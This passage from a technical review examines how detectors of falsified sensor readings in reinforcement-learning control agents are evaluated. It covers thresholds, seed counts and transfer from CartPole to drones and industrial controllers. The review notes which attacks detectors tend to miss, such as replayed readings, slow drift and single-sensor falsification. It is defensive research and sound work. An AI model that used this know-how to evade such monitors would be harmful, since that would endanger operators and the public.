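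Even the best detector did poorly on late readings. This row is the most relevant to security, because an attacker who replays recent genuine readings would produce the same kind of data. Each reading is a state the spacecraft really was in, and successive readings usually follow the physics, but they don't reflect the agent's latest action.

The size of an anomaly can change the result as much as the choice of detector. For exaggerated movements, PEDM's AUROC rose from 0.61 at the mildest setting to 0.93 at the strongest tested. An experimenter who chooses the setting after seeing the results can therefore produce almost any figure in between. Before running any detectors for the November study, Mittag and colleagues chose the settings by measuring how much each fault altered the data. They excluded 15 of the 54 combinations of task and fault because the effect was too erratic or the simulation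 became unstable.

OOD-RL-Bench covers only one task and one trained agent, and none of its anomalies changes in response to the detector. For the first five rows of the last table, the experimenters altered recorded episodes, so the agent never acted on the false readings. Those results can show whether a detector flags an alteration, but not whether it would do so before the spacecraft crashed.

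### Where the threshold comes from

The FPR at 95% TPR uses the anomalous test data to set a different threshold for each anomaly. That is acceptable for comparing detectors, but a defender who has never seen the attack can't find those thresholds.

The same habit makes ordinary detection rates look better than they are. Suppose a detector gives random scores to 20 attacked and 20 clean episodes, and the experimenter picks the threshold that best separates the two groups. Its balanced accuracy will average 0.59 instead of 0.50. Trying several detector settings and reporting the best one inflates the result further, as in Villanueva and colleagues' tests.

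Scoring thousands of individual steps doesn't solve this if they come from only 20 episodes, because neighbouring steps are so similar.

Tuning on separate data prevents this kind of luck but can still give the detector an unfair advantage. Aljaafari and colleagues tuned one of DEEDEE's constants on 100 episodes kept apart from the test set. If those episodes contained the same kinds of anomaly as the test set, the tuning used information about the anomalies that a real defender might not have.

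A fair procedure sets the threshold only on clean episodes that were not used to fit the detector. In the November study, Mittag and colleagues used separate sets of clean episodes to fit the detectors, learn the usual score at each step, set the thresholds and test.

A low false positive rate per episode requires many clean episodes. If the threshold is the highest score in n clean episodes, the chance that the next clean episode exceeds it is 1/(n + 1). With 20 episodes, this is almost 5 percent. Lowering it to 1 percent requires at least 99 clean episodes, which take very little computing time on CartPole.

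### How many agents are enough?

One trained agent may not be typical. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, trained 1,000 DQN agents on MountainCar with the same settings and different random seeds. The average score was about −425, but few agents scored close to that. Most scored around −450, and a smaller group scored around −250. If these were the only two scores, about one agent in eight would score −250, and an experiment with five agents would include none of them about half the time.

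Gym's limit of 200 steps would have hidden much of this difference, because an agent that needs 250 steps and one that needs 450 both score −200. Patterson and colleagues consider the limit far too short and suggest at least 10,000 steps. The difference matters for detection because agents from the two groups presumably drive the car differently, so a detector fitted to one agent's clean data could raise false alarms on another's.

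The usual way to express this uncertainty is a 95% confidence interval for the average. Its half-width is t × s/√n, where n is the number of agents, s is the standard deviation across them, and t is 4.30 for three agents and 2.26 for ten. If a detector's AUROC has a standard deviation of 0.05 across agents, the interval is ±0.12 with three agents and ±0.04 with ten. Results from three agents therefore can't distinguish an AUROC of 0.80 from one of 0.90.

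*How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) explains how to choose the number of seeds before the experiment, based on how often one is willing to be wrong. With the same standard deviation, the usual calculation gives about 17 agents per detector for an 80 percent chance of finding a difference of 0.05. Testing both detectors on the same agents can reduce this number because the differences between agents partly cancel.

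Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) report in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* that experiments in deep reinforcement learning usually have only three to ten runs. They ran five algorithms 100 times each on a set of 26 Atari games and found that some published rankings might be wrong. In one case, an algorithm seemed better than its rival mainly because its authors had reported the best score during training instead of the score at the end.

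Agarwal and colleagues recommend reporting confidence intervals and averaging only the middle half of the scores, so that a few extreme ones don't dominate. The intervals suit detection research better than the trimmed average does, because dropping the lowest quarter of the results would remove the agents on which the detector fails, and those would interest an attacker most. Patterson and colleagues make a similar objection about learning algorithms. On nearly every task they tested, some DQN agents fail catastrophically, and leaving those agents out hides a real weakness.

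A confidence interval describes the average agent, but a defender usually runs one particular agent. Patterson and colleagues therefore also describe *tolerance intervals*, which estimate the range that contains the results for, say, 90 percent of agents. As the experimenter adds agents, the width of a confidence interval shrinks towards zero, while a tolerance interval settles at the true spread. A simple one-sided tolerance interval needs 29 agents to give 95 percent confidence that the detector would do at least as well on 90 percent of new agents as it did on the worst of the 29.

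Running more episodes of one agent doesn't show how much results vary between agents. OOD-RL-Bench calculates its intervals from 20 episodes of the same agent, so they don't reflect that variation. The November study used ten agents per task and treated each agent as one observation. On Acrobot, PEDM's interval was narrow, from 0.901 to 0.906. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, a detector that looks for unusual combinations of state and action had an interval from 0.80 to 0.94.

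Small experiments can also mislead. In the November study's pilot, which used one agent and no clean twins, giving the detector the agent's actions seemed to raise the AUROC by 0.09. In the full experiment, the gain was 0.01. The researchers changed both the number of agents and the comparison, so it's unclear which change accounts for most of the difference.

Comparisons with weak baselines can also mislead. Patterson and colleagues repeated a well-known comparison on HalfCheetah in which a new learning algorithm had beaten an older one. When they gave the older algorithm better settings, it was competitive with the new one and sometimes probably better. They also advise researchers to include very simple baselines, which for detectors on these three tasks means the one-line physics checks.

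### A reporting template

The template below covers the points that most affect how a reader should interpret a detection result. The example entries are invented.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Task | CartPole-v1, default options, 500-step limit |
| Agents | 30 separately trained DQNs. Mean score without an attack 497, lowest 462 |
| Attack | Changes one pole-angle reading in 20 by up to 0.02 radians. Attacker doesn't know the detector. Mean score falls to 210 |
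| Labels | A transition is attacked if either state is false. Steps after the last false reading are counted separately |
| Data per agent | 50 clean episodes for fitting, 200 for the threshold and 200 for testing, plus 200 attacked episodes |
| Threshold | Set on clean data only, with a target of false alarms in 1% of episodes |
| False alarms | 1.3% of clean episodes, or about one every 13 minutes |
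| Detection | 88% of attacked episodes. Median delay 7 steps when caught |
| AUROC per step | 0.93 with matched-time negatives, 0.52 on the null baseline |
| Variation between agents | 95% confidence interval for the detection rate 84–92%. Worst agent 61% |
| Simple baseline | One-line physics check: 100% of attacked episodes, no false alarms |

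## What do results on these tasks say about deployed systems?

Even a carefully reported CartPole result comes from a system that has exact sensors, has unchanging physics and can be stopped without consequence. The table compares the three tasks with a small drone and with a controller in a factory or power plant.

| | Classic control | Drone | Industrial or energy controller |
|---|---|---|---|
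| Readings | 2 to 6 numbers | Satellite positioning, barometer, accelerometer, gyroscope, magnetometer, often cameras | Many on/off signals, temperatures, pressures and flows |
| Noise | None by default | Vibration, interference, weather | Sensor noise, communication delays |
| Hidden state | None | Wind and battery wear; position and velocity are only estimates | Wear, blockages, quality of materials |
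| Change over time | None | New routes, loads and weather | Ageing equipment, new products |
| Attacker's access | Whatever the experimenter grants, usually the readings | Signals aimed at the sensors, the data link, the software | The plant network, sometimes both readings and commands |
| Cost of a false alarm | None | An aborted mission or forced landing | Lost production, or a shutdown with its own risks |
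| After an alarm | End the episode | Keep flying with a backup controller | Hand over to an operator or safety system |

In CartPole, the agent receives the true state, but a drone has to estimate its position and velocity by combining several sensors, so one false sensor reading can distort several estimates. These estimates can also be wrong without an attack. *REFLEX* (2026), a paper on drones that recover from collisions, points out that a fast collision corrupts the estimates of both position and velocity. A detector on a drone would therefore have to distinguish attacks from collisions.

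Attackers of deployed systems may also have more access than those in most CartPole experiments, who can change the readings the agent receives but not the commands it sends to the cart. Rani and Franceschetti study an attacker who can change both. They cite the Stuxnet malware at an Iranian uranium enrichment facility and the attacks on Ukraine's power grid as evidence that control systems are targets, though neither case involved a reinforcement learning agent.

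A fixed threshold becomes unreliable as a deployed system changes over time. Suppose a detector's clean scores follow a bell curve and its false positive rate is 1 percent. If wear raises the average clean score by one standard deviation, the rate rises to 9 percent without any attack. Adjusting the threshold to recent data solves this, but lets an attacker who acts slowly try to shift what counts as normal. *Baiting AI* (2026), a study with an industrial testbed, found that detectors caught fewer slow manipulations. The researchers sometimes re-tuned thresholds after drift to keep the original false positive rate.

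The software in some deployed systems has exact relations like those in CartPole. An industrial controller follows programmed rules, and *SRLR* (2025) reconstructs these rules from data to check the controller's output. The method caught nearly all injected false outputs, but brief attacks that disabled the controller were harder to detect. Readers of such studies should check whether the scores are "point-adjusted", meaning that a single alarm during an attack counts as detecting every step of it. With this scoring, random alarms on 1 percent of steps would get full credit for a 500-step attack 99 percent of the time.

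### K-means on a simulated drone

Tan, Minn and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime Anomaly Detection for Drones*, tried k-means, the clustering method behind Majadas and colleagues' detector, on a much more realistic simulation, in which the open-source autopilot ArduPilot flew a drone in the Gazebo robot simulator. The researchers fitted k-means and four other standard detectors to 450 log entries from flights around the same four waypoints, and combined their outputs by vote. They also wrote 44 rules, such as the allowed throttle range in each phase of a flight.

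The table gives the percentage of log entries that raised an alarm.

| Test | K-means | Vote of five detectors | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roll sensor stuck at its maximum | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Dead barometer | 0 | 3 | 100 |
| Actuator at 70 percent capacity | 60 | 64 | 28 |
| Strong wind, drone fails its mission | 55 | 75 | 99 |
| Weaker wind, drone completes its mission | 0 | 1 | 97 |
| Normal flight on new routes (false alarms) | 0 | 0.6 | 2.3 |

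The stuck roll sensor was as easy to catch as the CartPole backdoor triggers, because its readings showed the drone upside down. Tan and colleagues think the detectors missed the barometer fault because the reading never changed suddenly, but k-means compares each entry with clean entries and ignores changes over time. A likelier cause is that the researchers deliberately left the data unscaled. When the barometer's status falls from 1 to 0, that adds only 1 to the squared distance, which a difference of a few units in altitude or speed easily outweighs.

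New routes caused false alarms, a problem that standard CartPole tests cannot reveal because every CartPole episode has the same mission. Local outlier factor, one of the five detectors, flagged 87 percent of normal entries from new routes. A neural network that predicts the next readings flagged 13 percent, even with its threshold at three standard deviations, where a Gaussian distribution would give 0.3 percent.

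The rules' low false positive rate is also uncertain. The published percentages fit four false alarms in 172 entries, although the paper lists 278 entries for this test. Even if the entries were independent, the 95 percent confidence interval for four in 172 would run from about 0.6 to 6 percent.

Tan and colleagues simulated faults rather than attacks, and they did not use a learned policy to fly the drone. *ARMOR* (2025) is more relevant because it studies a reinforcement learning controller under attacks on satellite positioning and four other kinds of sensor, but it also uses a simulator.

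### Do detector rankings carry over to larger tasks?

Obando-Ceron and Castro checked whether small tasks lead to the right conclusions about learning algorithms. A rough version of that check is possible for detectors, because in November 2026 Mittag and colleagues reported results for the same detectors on Acrobot, the Humanoid robot and a miniature version of the Atari game Breakout. They compressed Breakout's images to 128 numbers. The table shows the AUROCs of eight detectors, with their ranks among the study's eleven baseline detectors in brackets.

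| Detector | Acrobot (6 readings) | Humanoid (45) | Breakout (128) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single prediction network | 0.91 (1) | 0.96 (tied 4) | 0.82 (3) |
| PEDM | 0.90 (2) | 0.98 (1) | 0.81 (5) |
| DEXTER | 0.83 (4) | 0.96 (tied 4) | 0.84 (2) |
| Time-series features | 0.70 (7) | 0.97 (2) | 0.88 (1) |
| Kernel density | 0.70 (8) | 0.67 (10) | 0.69 (9) |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.65 (9) | 0.96 (3) | 0.80 (6) |
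| CUSUM on the readings | 0.60 (10) | 0.88 (9) | 0.59 (10) |
| Lyapunov divergence | 0.59 (11) | 0.66 (11) | 0.44 (11) |

Rank correlation measures how similar two orderings are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. For the eleven baseline detectors, the rank correlation is 0.53 between Acrobot and Humanoid and 0.62 between Acrobot and Breakout. Both figures are imprecise because there are so few detectors. The Acrobot ranking was better for identifying the weakest detectors than the strongest. Someone who used it to choose a detector for Humanoid or Breakout would have dropped time-series features, which came second on Humanoid and first on Breakout.

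Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a state is from the clean average, improved the most on Humanoid. The number of readings may explain much of this. Suppose a detector adds up the squared deviations of d independent readings, each in standard deviations. The clean total averages d and has a standard deviation of √(2d). If k readings shift by δ standard deviations, the average total rises by kδ², so the separation in standard deviations is

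kδ²/√(2d)

With δ = 1 and every reading shifted, this value is 1.7 for Acrobot's six readings and 4.7 for Humanoid's 45. With only one reading shifted, it is 0.29 for Acrobot and 0.11 for Humanoid. More sensors help this detector when a disturbance affects all of them, but make a disturbance that affects only one harder to detect. Three of the four faults behind the table altered either every reading or a random selection of them, which favours Humanoid. An attacker who can falsify only one sensor might be harder to catch on Humanoid than on Acrobot.

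Real readings are correlated, which gives a better detector a chance to notice that one sensor contradicts the others.

Nasvytis and colleagues also tested PEDM and DEXTER on Reacher, a simulated robot arm, with the same kinds of correlated sensor noise as on CartPole. Aljaafari and colleagues later added DEEDEE to the comparison. The table gives the range of AUROCs across three noise levels.

| Detector | CartPole, error depends on previous step | Reacher, same noise | CartPole, error depends on two steps earlier | Reacher, same noise |
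|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEDM | 0.55–0.60 | 0.81–0.87 | 0.51–0.62 | 0.50–0.51 |
| DEXTER | 0.81–0.93 | 0.67–0.97 | 0.85–0.90 | 0.60–0.63 |
| DEEDEE | 0.90–0.96 | 0.82–0.87 | 0.84–0.89 | 0.77–0.80 |

Testing only on CartPole would have led researchers to underestimate PEDM and overestimate DEXTER on some Reacher tests. PEDM was close to useless on CartPole but good on Reacher when each error depended on the previous one. DEXTER was good on CartPole but weak on Reacher when each error depended on the one two steps earlier.

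These AUROCs may again reflect scores that fell during the disturbance, but PEDM probably did detect the disturbance on Reacher. With CUSUM, it raised an alarm after 18 to 21 steps, which would be unlikely if its scores had fallen.

In *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation*, Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues (2025) tested a detector that uses five neural networks to reconstruct the next state and raises an alarm when all five do unusually badly. Its overall score was lowest on the smallest kind of task, with an AUROC of 0.76 on CartPole compared with 0.88 on Ant, a four-legged robot. The size of the task may not be the reason, because the researchers changed gravity, masses and the pole's length on CartPole but the strength of the motors on Ant. The promised guarantee of detection would be valuable in a deployed system, but the researchers calibrate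 the detector on clean data alone. That can control how often clean transitions raise alarms, but it can't guarantee that an unknown anomaly will raise one.

When no detector is best everywhere, an operator can run several. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a system with one monitor for erratic behaviour and another for lack of progress on the task. In simulated and real experiments, the combination led to earlier and more reliable intervention than any single monitor. However, two detectors that each raise false alarms on 1 percent of clean steps can together raise them on up to 2 percent.

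Detectors for agents that take images as input need a different kind of input themselves. In *A Simple Unified Framework for Anomaly Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Zhang, Sun and colleagues measured distances in the last hidden layer of an Atari agent's policy network instead of between raw pixels, and modelled the clean data separately for each action. Such a detector depends on the features the policy has learned, so results from one trained agent may not apply to another. CartPole detectors that work directly on the readings don't depend on those features.

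Detectors built for low-dimensional states don't apply directly to the many current agents that are language models. These agents read and write text, so their observations aren't a fixed list of physical variables, and no equation predicts the next web page or error message from the last one.

### What happens after the alarm?

An experimenter can end a CartPole episode at the first alarm, but a drone would fall if it responded to an alarm by switching off its motors. *Robust and Efficient AI-Based Attack Recovery in Autonomous Drones* (Ortiz Barbosa, Burbano and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual solution, the simplex architecture. A normal controller flies the drone until the alarm, and then a recovery controller steers it to a safe area. Xiong and colleagues instead repair the suspicious observation and keep using the original policy.

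In one example, false satellite signals make the drone seem higher than it is, so it descends. The detector flags the reported altitude because it doesn't fit the drone's commands. The recovery controller then replaces the reading with an altitude predicted from a physical model.

If the detector identifies the false sensor, the controller can keep using the others, which gave slightly better results in Ortiz Barbosa and colleagues' tests. Most detectors for the classic control tasks don't show which sensor is false, and DEXTER and DEEDEE lose this information by averaging their scores over all readings.

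Mission planners also have to choose the safe areas in advance. Ortiz Barbosa and colleagues propose that a language model could use the drone's camera images to choose a landing place, but have not yet evaluated this. They acknowledge that the model might pick somewhere unsafe or unreachable, and that attackers could target the model.

No single backup suits every situation. *How Tuning, Reference Preview, Actuator Modeling, and Fallback Policies Change Quadrotor Controller Comparisons* (2026) tested two backup rules in simulation for when the main controller could not compute a valid command. With full motor power, the quadrotor completed all four test flights under the first rule and none under the second. With reduced power, it completed none under the first and one under the second. A detector's alarm could lead to a safe landing or a crash, depending on which rule the designers chose.

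Three other studies from 2026 show how far tests of recovery have come:

- *RAYA* (2026) flew a real miniature drone in artificial wind, with either a weakened motor or an inaccurate model of the aerodynamics. The drone completed all five flights in each condition, though it touched the floor once. With five successes in five flights, the 95 percent confidence interval for the success rate still starts at 48 percent.
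- In *Active Reachability Learning for Humanoid Recoverability Monitoring* (2026), a walking robot switches to a balancing policy when its monitor predicts a fall or is too uncertain. The measured results come from simulation, with a qualitative demonstration on a real robot.
- *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) measured the effect of stopping at the alarm. On one benchmark, 22.69 percent of trajectories were still unsafe, presumably because some alarms came too late or not at all.

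A detector can make a drone less safe if each alarm switches the drone to a backup controller, because the switch carries its own risk. Suppose attackers target one flight in 1,000, an undetected attack crashes the drone 80 percent of the time, and a switch to the backup crashes it 2 percent of the time. A detector that catches 90 percent of attacks then prevents about 0.7 crashes per 1,000 flights. If it raises a false alarm on 1 percent of clean flights, the unnecessary switches cause 0.2 crashes. At a false alarm rate of 5 percent, they cause 1.0 crashes, and the drone would be safer without the detector. A CartPole experiment can estimate the detection and false alarm rates, but not the risk of the switch.

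Speed also matters in deployed systems, because a drone keeps moving while the detector calculates, whereas a simulator waits. REFLEX cites a small neural network that controls a drone 500 times per second, which leaves 2 milliseconds per decision. In Mittag and colleagues' timing tests, DEXTER took 4 to 117 milliseconds per transition, depending on the task, and PEDM took 0.08 to 1.2. Tan and colleagues' full system took about 1.3 seconds per log entry on a Raspberry Pi, a small computer that can fly a drone. They consider this fast enough, although an object in free fall drops about eight metres in that time.

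### "It works on CartPole" and "it fails on CartPole"

Whether a detector's success on a small task is a sign of promise, as researchers often assume, depends on why it succeeded. If it caught false readings because the clean residuals were practically zero, sensor noise may remove the advantage, and the success is little evidence that it would work on a drone. If it still beats the one-line physics checks after the experimenter adds realistic noise, researchers have a better reason to try it on a larger system. Even then, the tests do not cover new routes, worn equipment or an attacker who also controls the commands.

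Failure on CartPole seems more informative than success, because an attack on four noiseless readings should be easy to detect. But PEDM's results on Reacher show that failure on a simple task doesn't always predict failure on a harder one. Having few variables can also help the attacker. Someone who falsifies all four CartPole readings only has to make them consistent with each other, while someone who controls one of a drone's sensors has to keep its readings consistent with accurate readings from the others.

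A failure on these tasks is more likely to carry over to deployed systems when the detector lacks the information it needs to notice the attack. For example, a detector that examines each observation separately can't notice a swap like the one in Majadas and colleagues' maze, however many sensors the system has. A low AUROC without an explanation like this is a much weaker reason to abandon a method.

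Defenders of small testbeds can reply that they use CartPole to isolate one mechanism at a time and to find mistakes before they do much damage, not to stand in for a drone. In the drone study, for example, Tan and colleagues left their readings unscaled, and DBSCAN, one of their five detectors, caught only about 3 percent of the entries in either wind test. Villanueva and colleagues' tests on MountainCar and Acrobot had already shown how much DBSCAN depends on scaling. Those results are a good reason to try scaling the drone readings, though they don't prove it would fix the detector, and the existing flight logs would be enough to test it.
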